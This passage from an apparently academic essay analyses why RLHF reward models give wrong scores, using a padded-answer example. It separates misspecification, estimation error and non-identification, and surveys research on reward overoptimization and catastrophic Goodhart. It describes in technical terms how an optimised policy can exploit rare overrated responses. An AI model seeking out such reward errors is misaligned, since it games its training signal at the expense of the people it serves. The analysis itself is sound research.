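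The experiment excludes misspecification caused by the labels, because they record the gold model's preferences exactly and so can't differ from the true reward. Gao and colleagues say that they didn't capture the further overoptimization that comes from a mismatch between labels and human intent. But the experiment doesn't exclude a model class that is too small to contain the true reward. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, and a network with 3 million parameters probably can't compute everything that one with 6 billion does. With the amount of data held constant, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. This trend is consistent with misspecification, since the larger classes may have come closer to containing the true reward, but also with estimation error, since larger pretrained networks may learn more from the same labels.

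### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues give the most precise argument that the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, can fail when the reward is wrong. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Their result depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with extremely large errors, and specifically on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of X exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

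If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite mean, then for any target however high and any divergence however small, some policy has an average learned reward above the target and a divergence below that limit. The proof constructs the policy. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, and raise the probability of responses that score above t until it equals c/t. Those responses contribute at least c to the average. The price in KL divergence is roughly

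(c/t) · log(1 / P(U > t))

where P is the probability under the reference policy. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the price goes to zero as the threshold rises.

The table shows an illustrative calculation with c = 10. The reference policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
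|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The policy in every row gains at least about 10 points of learned reward. In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy writes a vastly overrated response once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. If the true reward V is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the divergence is this small, so nearly all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem also applies to language models because the policy alone chooses each token and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can reproduce any reweighting of the responses.

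The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow. They expect trouble if developers instead hold the divergence near a target value, because a policy can then gain more by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

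By contrast, they also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens. The exact solution for the policy suggests why. It multiplies each response's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When X is independent of V, the second factor changes the amount of error in the policy's responses but not the distribution of V.

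Independence is a strong condition, and zero average error is not enough to replace it. In one counterexample, the true reward V follows a standard normal distribution. The error X has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A response with a very high learned reward U then almost certainly has a V in that range and a large error. Kwa and colleagues say the average V approaches zero as one selects for ever higher U. The limit is actually 1, because responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high U. With either limit, the average true reward stops rising.

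Existing reward models don't appear to meet the condition for catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with an open reward model of similar size, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that the reward model would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. They didn't search the whole space of sequences, one test on random tokens was ambiguous, and light tails in U don't strictly prove light tails in X. Still, heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it instead to dependence between error and true reward.

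The title of *Catastrophic Goodhart* refers to "reward misspecification", but the paper's theorem holds whatever the source of the error. Kwa and colleagues say that learned rewards are misspecified "due to insufficient data, human biases, and other factors". A shortage of labels would do as much damage as a poor model class if it produced the same tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and their theorem also holds whatever the source of that discrepancy. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is of the weak kind, since the policy ends up about as good as the reference policy. Both theorems support the claim that a wrong score can do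 harm whatever its cause, so they can't show that the cause is misspecification.

### When the same model class fits the new labels

The main objection is that developers can often fix the score without changing the model class. In the length example, labels on longer answers corrected most of the error, so the class already contained a good reward function. If the labels also record what the developers want, the error isn't misspecification in either sense introduced at the start.

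People who call these errors misspecification can reply that the score of a 2,000-word answer depends not only on the model class but also on the loss function, the distribution of the comparisons, and the training algorithm's tendency to pick one well-fitting function over another. Developers chose all of these, and together they specify the wrong reward.

The reply is stronger when it concerns the reward model's own training objective. Training minimises the average loss on pairs from the labelled source, but the developers need accurate scores on the responses that the optimised policy will write. If the source contains none of those responses, errors on them add nothing to the average, and a larger sample only estimates the wrong average more precisely. On this view, the misspecified objective is the one used to train the reward model. This is probably the best version of the view, because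 it explains, without assuming that the network is too small or the annotators are mistaken, why more data from the same source does not help.

It also changes what the name predicts. If the data are part of the specification, then labelling new kinds of response corrects the specification, and someone who calls the error misspecification has no reason to expect new labels to fail. A calculation by Gao and colleagues points the same way. Suppose that a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages and that developers train a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

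d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The gain from relabelling, β · d · log k, comes entirely from the term that Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. Relabelling leaves the regressional part unchanged. They derive this from simplifying assumptions, which must fail when k is large enough, and they didn't test it. But if it is even roughly right, labels on new responses would reduce the damage that looks most like misspecification.

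A drawback of the wider definition of misspecification is that it puts very different faults under one name, whereas some taxonomies list misgeneralization separately. Developers need another kind of model if people's preferences are cyclic, but a few thousand labels may be enough to fix a reward model that overrates long answers because annotators never saw any.

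## The case for a third category: rewards the data leave undetermined

Neither misspecification nor estimation error is a good name for the error in the length example. Economists would call it an identification problem.

### Statistical problems and identification problems

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical problems in learning from data, which arise because the sample is finite, from identification problems, which would remain even if the sample were unlimited. A larger sample makes the conclusions that researchers can already draw more precise, but new kinds of conclusion require knowing more about the population or sampling it differently.

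His first example is extrapolation. Suppose researchers want to know the average of an outcome y when another variable x has the value x₀. The point x₀ is on the support of the data if observations have a positive probability of falling within any distance of x₀, however small, and off the support otherwise. On the support, researchers can average the outcomes observed in a window around x₀ and narrow the window as the sample grows. If the true average varies continuously with x and the outcomes have finite variance, this estimate converges to the right answer. Off the support, the window eventually contains no observations. No method can then determine the average at x₀ without further assumptions, because the data would have the same distribution whatever that average was.

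In the length example, x is the number of words and the support runs from 50 to 200. Assuming that the reward is continuous doesn't limit its value at 2,000 words. Continuity implies that the reward stays close to 2 at lengths close enough to 200 words, but it doesn't determine whether 250 words is close enough. A stronger assumption, which is true of the curve in the example, is that the reward never changes by more than one point per 100 words. A 250-word answer must then have a reward between 1.5 and 2.5 points, and a 2,000-word answer between −16 and 20. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this partial identification, because the data and the assumptions narrow the unknown quantity to a set of values but not to a single value.

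Researchers more often assume a formula, such as a straight line, which gives a single value at every length (20 points at 2,000 words). Statistical tests can detect a wrong formula if it fails on the support, but Manski calls a failure that occurs only off the support "inherently not detectable". Two researchers whose formulas agree on the support can therefore disagree indefinitely about the value at 2,000 words. They can argue about which formula is more plausible or collect data where the formulas differ.

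The same problem can occur when no single feature of a response is unusual. Suppose annotators see answers of many lengths, but every answer contains exactly one useful fact per 50 words. They prefer the longer answers, and the reward rises by half a point with each fact and its 50 words. These comparisons don't determine whether people value the words or the facts. The data fit a reward of one point per 100 words, half a point per fact, or one point per fact minus one point per 100 words. For a 200-word answer with only one fact, these formulas give 2, 0.5 and −1. Manski describes the general case, in which one variable is a function of another throughout the population. Assuming a linear reward can solve the problem if that function is curved, but not here, because the number of facts is proportional to the number of words.

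### The identified set

For a reward model, the identified set contains every reward function in the model class that fits the full distribution of labelled comparisons as well as any function in the class can. Knowing the full distribution means knowing the exact choice probabilities for every pair that the source can produce. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward r* is in the class, the identified set is

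{ r in the class : r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) for every such pair }

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work with nearly the same object, which they call the feasible set. It contains every reward consistent with all the comparisons, demonstrations and other feedback. They say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward.

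They also measure how much this ambiguity matters for a given use. For every possible decision, they find the largest loss under any reward in the feasible set. They call the smallest of these worst-case losses the uninformativeness of the feedback. Suppose developers want to know how much better a 2,000-word answer is than a 200-word one, and assume again that the reward changes by at most a point per 100 words. The difference could be anything from −18 to 18. The safest estimate is zero, which may be wrong by as much as 18 points, so the labels are almost useless for this question. If the longer answer has only 250 words, the largest possible error is half a point, and the same labels are nearly sufficient.

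The identified set normally also leaves each prompt's constant free. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that this matters when developers want to guarantee an absolute level of reward, such as minimum welfare. The calculations below remove the free constant by fixing the score of a 200-word answer at 2.

### Splitting the error at one response

Consider a single response y. Let r̂ be the fitted reward model, and let r_∞ be the model that the same training procedure would produce with unlimited comparisons from the same source. Let r_near be the member of the identified set whose score for y is nearest to the truth. Then

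r̂(y) − r*(y) = [r̂(y) − r_∞(y)] + [r_∞(y) − r_near(y)] + [r_near(y) − r*(y)]

The first bracket is estimation error. The middle bracket is the error from non-identification, which arises because training had to select one function from several that fit the labels equally well. The last is misspecification in either sense of the word, the error that would remain even if training had selected the best available member of the identified set. This split applies Manski's distinction to one score and keeps the terms of learning theory for the rest, and it is not a standard result.

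Suppose the class in the length example contains curves that can bend at 200, 300, 400 words and so on, and that training continues the last slope it learned. With few labels, the fitted slope is 1.1 points per 100 words instead of 1, and the fitted model gives a 2,000-word answer 21.8 points. Unlimited data would bring this down to 20, but the true reward is −14. Of the 35.8-point error, 1.8 points are estimation error and 34 come from non-identification. None of it is misspecification, because the class contains the true curve.

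The brackets can also have opposite signs. If the fitted slope had been 0.9, the score would have been 18.2. More comparisons from the same range would have raised it to 20, removing the estimation error but making the score less accurate.

The architecture, the pretraining and the optimiser determine the middle bracket. Lazzati and Metelli's word "arbitrary" is logically right, since nothing in the labels favours one member of the set over another, but it may be too strong for a pretrained network. A language model is trained on a great deal of text, including complaints about padding, before it is trained on any comparisons, so its prediction about a long answer may be better than random. Still, some of the choice seems accidental. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that the random seed used in pretraining strongly influences the resulting policies. Two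 developers with the same unlimited labels could therefore have different errors from non-identification.

### Coverage error

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Steier (2025), makes a similar distinction between two ways that learning from a fixed dataset can fail. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that the result is close to the best one with high probability.) In a coverage failure, the function class is right, but the data match the best policy's behaviour poorly. The remedy is more or better data. In a misspecification failure, the data cover that behaviour well but the class is wrong, so the algorithm fits the wrong function with confidence. The remedy is a richer class or a method less sensitive to the error. When both failures occur together, Steier divides the total error into approximation, estimation and coverage error, and describes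 their interaction as an open problem.

Steier's approximation error corresponds to misspecification in the strict sense. His coverage error includes both cases where the relevant data are scarce, as in the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, and cases where they don't exist, as in the length example, so it differs from the error caused by non-identification. In the split above, scarcity causes estimation error, provided the source keeps supplying the scarce comparisons.

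In the guarantees that Steier surveys, a larger finite coverage coefficient raises the number of samples needed, whereas an infinite one makes reliable improvement impossible without further assumptions. His term "coverage error" is convenient for someone deciding where to collect data, because labels on the neglected kinds of response help in both cases. But someone deciding whether to buy more labels of the same kind needs to know whether the coefficient is finite.

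*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* comes closer to separating the cases. It warns that guarantees can be weak even when the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, because the compared responses may hardly differ in some directions. If the reference policy gives some responses zero probability, the method can exclude them, but it then has no guarantee for them. By contrast, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a single "reward shift error" that depends on both the reward model's training error and a coverage coefficient. Developers can reduce this error by fitting the labelled distribution better or by collecting data closer to what the policy generates. The term is enough to bound the total error, but it doesn't show how much of that error more labels from the old source would remove.

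### Formal results on ambiguous rewards

Some writers already distinguish reward ambiguity from misspecification. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts the failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. The thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* makes a similar distinction for methods that infer a reward from behaviour. Several rewards may fit the same behaviour, and the method may also assume the wrong link between what people want and what they do. Correcting that assumption would not necessarily remove the ambiguity.

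The most general treatment is by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They represent a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. They represent what the developers want to compute, such as an optimal policy, as a second function g. The data are sufficient for that purpose if

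f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A large identified set is harmless when all its members lead to the same policy. In the length example, if the policy could write no more than 200 words, every member would give 200-word answers the highest reward. The ambiguity about longer answers matters only when the policy can write them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first describes all the rewards that would produce the same comparisons, then examines what guarantees are still possible.

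Comparisons can determine more of the reward than the length example might suggest. Skalse and colleagues divide a task into steps, each with its own reward, and consider an annotator who compares whole sequences of steps with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They prove that if the annotator compares every sequence that can occur, unlimited data determine the total reward of each one, up to a single constant. The data leave open only how each total is divided among the steps, and the rewards of steps that can never occur. The annotator's errors help because how often the annotator chooses one sequence over another reveals the difference between their total rewards, whereas error-free choices would reveal only which total is higher.

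These results assume that the comparisons cover everything. Skalse and colleagues leave restricted comparisons to future work, giving a minimum and maximum length as an example, as in the length example. They do discuss learning a reward in one environment and using it in another where very different states are reachable. No guarantee is possible in that case, and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit equally well. A reward model is in much the same position when the policy moves to kinds of response that the labelling source never produced.

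Ambiguity can also affect responses that annotators have compared many times. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators whose choices depend on the reward, their level of attention, and a default leaning. If they prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, the reward gap might be one point with full attention, two points with half as much, or zero if the default leaning explains the whole result. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default leanings reproduces the data exactly. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind therefore can't recover the reward that annotators would express after careful thought. Labels on longer answers wouldn't remove this ambiguity either, if annotators chose in the same way.

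A different kind of label can sometimes determine rewards that comparisons leave undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone don't determine these two values, but adding the probabilities that a response passes each of two fixed thresholds does. The proof applies only on the support of the labelled distribution.

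### Low average error and bad policies

A sceptic might reply that if a language model writes the labelled responses, it will eventually produce every string, so no response is outside the support. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that the data would then determine the rewards of whole responses up to constants.

This is true with unlimited data but offers little protection in practice. Suppose the reward model's average absolute error over the source's responses is ε, and the source produces response y with probability p(y). The error at y can be as large as ε / p(y). If there are finitely many possible responses and the source gives each a positive probability, a small enough ε guarantees a small error everywhere. When no error exceeds δ, a policy that maximises the score loses at most 2δ compared with the best policy. But for any fixed ε above zero, some sources make a terrible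 response y so rare that a model with that average error can still give y the highest score.

For text, the guarantee requires an extremely small average error. If the source gives each of 500 successive tokens a probability of one half, p(y) is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and the average error must be below that figure to rule out an error of one point at y. A KL penalty may keep the policy away from such a response, but it doesn't correct the reward model's score for it.

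A more useful identified set would therefore include every reward function whose loss on the labelled distribution is within some small tolerance of the best. Developers could set the tolerance according to the largest number of labels they could ever afford. In the length example, the set would be practically as wide with one padded 2,000-word answer in every 10¹⁷ as with none. A drawback of this definition is that the boundary between estimation error and non-identification depends on the budget, as the result of the unlimited-sample test did.

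### Does the category depend on the model class?

A more serious objection is that every assumption about the true reward removes functions from the identified set, so people can move an error out of this category by describing the class differently. The table applies the split to the 2,000-word answer for three classes, assuming training continues the learned slope of 1.1 in each.

| Model class | Scores the data allow | Estimation error | Non-identification | Misspecification |
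|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that can bend beyond 200 words | Any | 1.8 | 34 | 0 |
| Such curves, but never falling | 2 or more | 1.8 | 18 | 16 |
| Straight lines | 20 | 1.8 | 0 | 34 |

The labels and the fitted score are the same in every row. An opponent of the third category can even restrict the class to the functions that the training program would actually return, because a program with fixed settings and a fixed seed returns one function for each dataset. Unlimited data would then always determine the score, and all remaining error would count as misspecification.

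Strong assumptions can also be correct and save a lot of labelling. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known properties, a fairly small number of comparisons can in principle generalise to all behaviour. This is why the unseen fourth response in Zhu and colleagues' example gets the right score. But the paper adds that in practice, people generally don't know whether the reward has that form or which comparisons to collect.

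The reply to the objection is that identification always depends on assumptions, and the useful question is how believable they are. Manski recommends starting with what the data establish on their own, then adding stronger and stronger assumptions to see how far each narrows the answer. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The first row of the table is the closest to what the data establish on their own. Anyone who prefers the last row has to defend the claim that people value every additional hundred words equally at any length. They can't defend it by citing the fit to the labels, because the other two classes fit them just as well.

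Developers of neural reward models rarely make such a claim. They choose a network because it trains well, and nobody decides how the training procedure extrapolates. A model class that includes only what the program would return describes the program accurately, but it doesn't express anyone's belief about what people value. That seems a good reason to say that the data left the reward for 2,000-word answers undetermined. If the developers had chosen straight lines because they believed that longer answers are always better, the error would be misspecification, and they would need a different model class as well as labels on long answers.

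## Whether more samples from the same source reduce the error

The effect of further labels from the same source depends on the model class, because the class determines what labels on short answers imply about long ones. A smoother version of the length example makes this exact. Let x be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and let its true reward be

x − 0.25x²

The true reward rises to 1 at 200 words and falls back to 0 at 400. Annotators see only answers of up to 100 words, with every length equally common. To keep the algebra simple, they score each answer instead of comparing two, and each score is the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The policy may write answers of up to 400 words.

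### Three model classes and one set of labels

Suppose the developers fit a straight line by least squares. As the labels accumulate, the fit converges to 0.75x + 0.04. Between 0 and 100 words, this line has a root-mean-square error of about 0.02, a fiftieth of the noise in one label. At 400 words it predicts 3.04, although the true reward is 0. A policy that maximises the score therefore writes 400 words and gets a true reward of 0, when stopping at 200 would have given it 1. More labels reduce only the variance of the prediction. With 10,000 labels, the prediction at 400 words has a standard error of 0.12 but is still 3.04 too high on average.

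Now suppose they fit a quadratic curve, so the class contains the true reward. The fitted score at 400 words converges to the right value, but slowly. With n labels, its standard error is about 164/√n, compared with an average of 1.7/√n between 0 and 100 words, where the data lies. Matching that average accuracy at 400 words therefore takes about 9,000 times as many labels. An average standard error of 0.1 inside the data takes about 300 labels, but the same error at 400 words takes 2.7 million. With 10,000 labels, the fitted curve is still rising at 400 words in about 14% of datasets, and the policy then writes the longest answers it can. With 100,000 labels, this happens in fewer than one dataset in 2,000.

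With fewer than about 2,900 labels, the straight line has a smaller expected squared error at 400 words than the curve, because the curve's prediction varies so much from one dataset to another. Developers would need about 11,000 labels for a standard significance test to have a 50% chance of rejecting the line.

A third possibility is a table with a separate score for each ten-word range. Its error between 0 and 100 words also settles at about 0.02, because the reward changes a little within each range. The entries for 200 and 400 words keep their starting values however many short answers are labeled. A starting value of 0 happens to be right at 400 words but is wrong by 1 at 200 words.

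The line's error is misspecification, the curve's is estimation error, and the table's comes from non-identification, even though the true reward and the labels are the same in all three.

Real sources may include a few long answers, so the last column of the table below shows the case where one label in 1,000 is for a 400-word answer. All the figures are for unlimited labels.

| Model class | Average error, 0 to 100 words | Error at 400 words | Error at 400 words with rare long answers |
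|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.02 | 3.04 | 2.65 |
| Quadratic curve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for each ten-word range | 0.02 | Depends on the starting value | 0 |

The rare labels hardly move the line, because they cover only one answer in 1,000 and least squares mostly fits the rest. With these labels, the curve and the table are almost equally accurate at 400 words, with standard errors of about 31/√n and 32/√n. So once the source supplies even a few relevant labels, knowing the formula for the curve improves the estimate very little.

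### Larger classes that also contain the true reward

Developers who don't know the true formula might choose a larger class to be safe. The classes of cubic and quartic curves also contain the true reward, with the extra coefficients equal to zero. The next table shows, for each class, how many labels of up to 100 words are needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| Highest power of x | Labels needed on average, 0 to 100 words | Labels needed at 400 words |
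|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 2.7 million |
| 3 | 400 | 500 million |
| 4 | 500 | 96 billion |

No row has misspecification, and in every row the error at 400 words eventually goes to zero. But each extra power adds 100 to the number of labels needed inside the data and multiplies the number needed at 400 words by almost 200. With enough powers, the class is as uninformative about 400 words as the table of separate scores, for any affordable number of labels. A neural network's inductive bias may keep it from extrapolating as wildly as a high-degree polynomial, but then its accuracy at 400 words depends on that bias as well as on the labels.

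### When the class is wrong

Statisticians call this covariate shift. The inputs come from a different distribution at test time, while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Optimising a policy causes covariate shift if annotators would judge a given response the same way regardless of what produced it.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the basic result, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the best model in the class for the training inputs. If the class contains the truth, that model is also the best for the test inputs. If it doesn't, as when the truth is quadratic and the class is linear, the best model for the test inputs can differ drastically from the best for the training inputs. The remedy is to weight each training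 example by the density ratio, which is the density of its input at test time divided by its density in training.

In the length example, if a policy writes only answers of 80 to 100 words, labels in that range would get a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0. With unlimited labels, this weighting reduces the straight line's error on those answers from 0.023 to 0.0007, because the line no longer has to fit the shorter ones. For the quadratic curve, the same weighting discards four-fifths of the labels, which also carry information about the curve, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 3.3 times as many labels.

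No weight exists for a policy that writes 400 words, because the ratio's denominator would be zero. Wider data help the straight line, but not enough. If annotators scored answers evenly from 0 to 400 words, the best line would be flat at 0.67. Its error at 400 words would fall from 3.04 to 0.67, but its average error on answers of up to 100 words would rise from 0.02 to 0.33. A flat line would also give the policy no reason to prefer 200 words to any other length.

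This problem can also affect very flexible models. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, a method that covers linear models, very flexible smooth ones and a simplified account of wide neural networks. They prove that the fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs when the samples are unweighted, and to the best one for the test inputs when they are weighted correctly. These two approximations still differ whenever the truth lies outside the model class, for example because it has a jump and the class contains only smooth functions. They add that making a model larger brings it closer to containing the truth, which should make it less sensitive to the shift.

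### When the class is right

The most favourable result for buying more of the same labels comes from Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They assume that the class contains the truth and has a fixed number of parameters. Once n is large enough, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data has an excess loss on the target of order

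Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S, the Fisher information matrix of the source, measures how precisely source labels determine each combination of parameters. I_T, the Fisher information matrix of the target, measures how much an error in each combination matters on the target. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method using the same data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

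In the length example with a quadratic curve, the trace is 3 when the target is the same as the source and about 26,800 when the policy writes answers close to 400 words. The square root of 26,800 is about 164, the figure in the standard error. This square root is also Zhu and colleagues' coverage coefficient, calculated for scores instead of comparisons. Like their coefficient, it can be finite when the density ratio is infinite, as happens in this example.

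Ge and colleagues include logistic regression among their cases, and reward model training takes this form when the reward is linear. The labelled inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is the same sphere moved a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the true labels. With n labels, the error is of order (d + r²)/n, so when r is large, doubling it takes about four times as many labels to keep the error the same. The error grows no faster than this because a linear model can only get the slope wrong, whereas in the length example the errors from higher powers can grow faster with distance.

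Ge and colleagues argue that assuming a well-specified model suits modern practice, because large models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well-specified. But the proofs also require the source's Fisher information to be invertible, meaning that every change in the parameters must change what the model predicts on the source. A network with far more parameters than its labels can determine fails this condition. The formula then gives no bound, for the same reason that the coverage coefficient can be infinite for a flexible class. Ge and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

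### When the class is almost right

The error far from the data can be large even when a large class contains a function very close to the true reward, but not the true reward itself. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves this for least squares. It assumes that some function in the class is within ε of the truth on every possible input, and that no input is more than C times as common at test time as in training. Even with unlimited data, least squares can then have a mean squared error of almost C · ε² on the test inputs, while that function's error is at most ε².

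Their construction needs only two candidate functions. Take ε = 0.01 and C = 2,500. One function is wrong by 0.01 on every response. The other is wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on one rare kind of response, which makes up 1 in 2,500 responses from the source, and exactly right on the rest. Averaged over the source, the squared error of the first function is 0.0001 and that of the second is slightly lower. Least squares therefore picks the second, even with unlimited labels. A policy that writes only the rare kind then gets scores that are wrong by almost 0.5.

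Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. They let an adversary choose the test distribution after seeing the fitted model. This is pessimistic for most uses of regression but seems about right when a policy is optimised against the scores. For text, C can also be as large as the density ratio calculated earlier. The bound is useless at that size, but it describes the worst case, and real errors may be spread more evenly.

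Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares the losses of each pair of candidate functions only on responses where their scores differ by at least some threshold, such as 3ε. It then picks the function whose worst result across these comparisons is best. In the two-function example, the scores differ by 0.03 or more only on the rare kind of response. The second function's slightly smaller error everywhere else therefore no longer offsets its large error there, and the method picks the first function. In general, the method's mean squared error on the test inputs is at most 17ε² plus a term of order C/n. With ε = 0.01 and unlimited labels, that allows an error of about 0.04 instead of 0.5.

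This shows that a better use of the same labels can sometimes remove an error that more labels can't. But Amortila and colleagues say that the method doesn't appear computationally tractable as written. It also needs C to be finite, so it doesn't help with 400-word responses if none of them are labeled. And it requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth on every response. If the best function is close only on average over the source, they show that no method that chooses from the class can avoid the amplification.

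### Which responses "estimation error" refers to

Some papers claim to reduce reward models' estimation error but define that error only on the labelled distribution. One example is *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), which creates artificial preference pairs without generating text. Its method takes the language model's internal representation of each labelled response, compresses it to 16 numbers, adds a little random noise and expands the result. Each variant keeps the label of the original response, "preferred" or "rejected". The method then discards the less plausible variants, so the artificial pairs stay close to the real ones.

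Their second theorem gives conditions under which enough artificial pairs reduce the estimation error. It uses the textbook definition of that error, which averages over the distribution of the original preference data, so the theorem could hold even if the score of a 2,000-word answer stayed as wrong as before. The proof also compares only upper bounds on the two errors, and a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that its error is smaller.

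The experiments do show that more pairs help near the data. Tao and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 real pairs and on eight times as many, most of them artificial. They used each model to choose the best of 16 responses and scored the choices with a stronger reward model. With the larger set, the average score rose from 1.43 to about 2.2 on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 0.78 to about 1.5 on summaries. Choosing the best of 16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8.

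The score on the first dataset fell from 1.43 to 0.94 when Tao and colleagues sampled more widely, drawing artificial representations from a single normal distribution fitted to all the representations. Too much noise in their own method also removed most of the gain. An inherited label is reliable only near the response that an annotator judged, so developers can use the technique to fill in the labelled region but not to learn what people think beyond it.

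### What scaling experiments suggest about large reward models

Unlike a table of separate scores, a pretrained network can change its scores for one kind of question when it is trained on another. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on votes from the mathematics board of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it picked the better response 83.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the same model trained on votes from the whole site. The mathematics votes evidently changed its scores for chat and safety questions, mostly for the better.

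Wang and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from StackExchange and measured the loss on test sets from other sources. On adversarial tests, where the bad response is well written but off-topic or contains a planted error, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. They suggest that too little training data may cause the weaknesses that policies exploit. This is the best recent evidence for the estimation-error view, but StackExchange is a very broad source. Its users regularly see fluent but wrong answers and vote them down, so the result is closer to the case where one label in 1,000 is for a long answer than to the case where none is.

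Their other results fit that view less well. On tests with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the larger models kept improving on more of the test sets as training data grew, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. A model class that is too small would produce this pattern, though a small model may also just learn more slowly. On tests of subjective preference, more data made no clear difference at any size. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to the test labels. With more training data, their models' scores depended less on length and style, but some of the people and AI systems that labelled the tests still favoured longer or richer responses. More StackExchange votes can't correct this mismatch, because they don't record those annotators' preferences.

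The source mattered a great deal even when the number of pairs was fixed. With 800,000 pairs each, StackExchange gave 76.7% accuracy on another benchmark, RMB, while Quora gave 66.1% and Reddit 59.5%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers one explanation. It measures connectivity, which is how well a training set's comparisons connect to the responses in a test set, and the size of the score gap the model learns between better and worse responses. Reward models trained on two safety datasets learned reasonably large gaps but had low connectivity to the test responses, and they did worse than a model trained on SHP, a third preference dataset. High connectivity was also not enough when the learned gaps were small.

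*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests each reward model on held-out pairs from its training source and on pairs from sources not used in its training. The second test is needed because the first can't show whether more samples from the same source reduce errors outside it. The title indicates that gains on the first test don't always carry over to the second.

All of these tests use fixed sets of responses, so no policy searches for the reward model's mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* comes closer to such a search. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of annotators and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of the large model's comparisons. The smaller models then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The main measure was the peak, the largest true gain that any amount of selection achieved.

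The peak rose with the number of comparisons M roughly as a + b · √(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward models, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while a formula in √M explained only 80.3%. This growth is very slow. If the formula continued to hold, raising the peak again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula in log M fitted the smallest models almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow.

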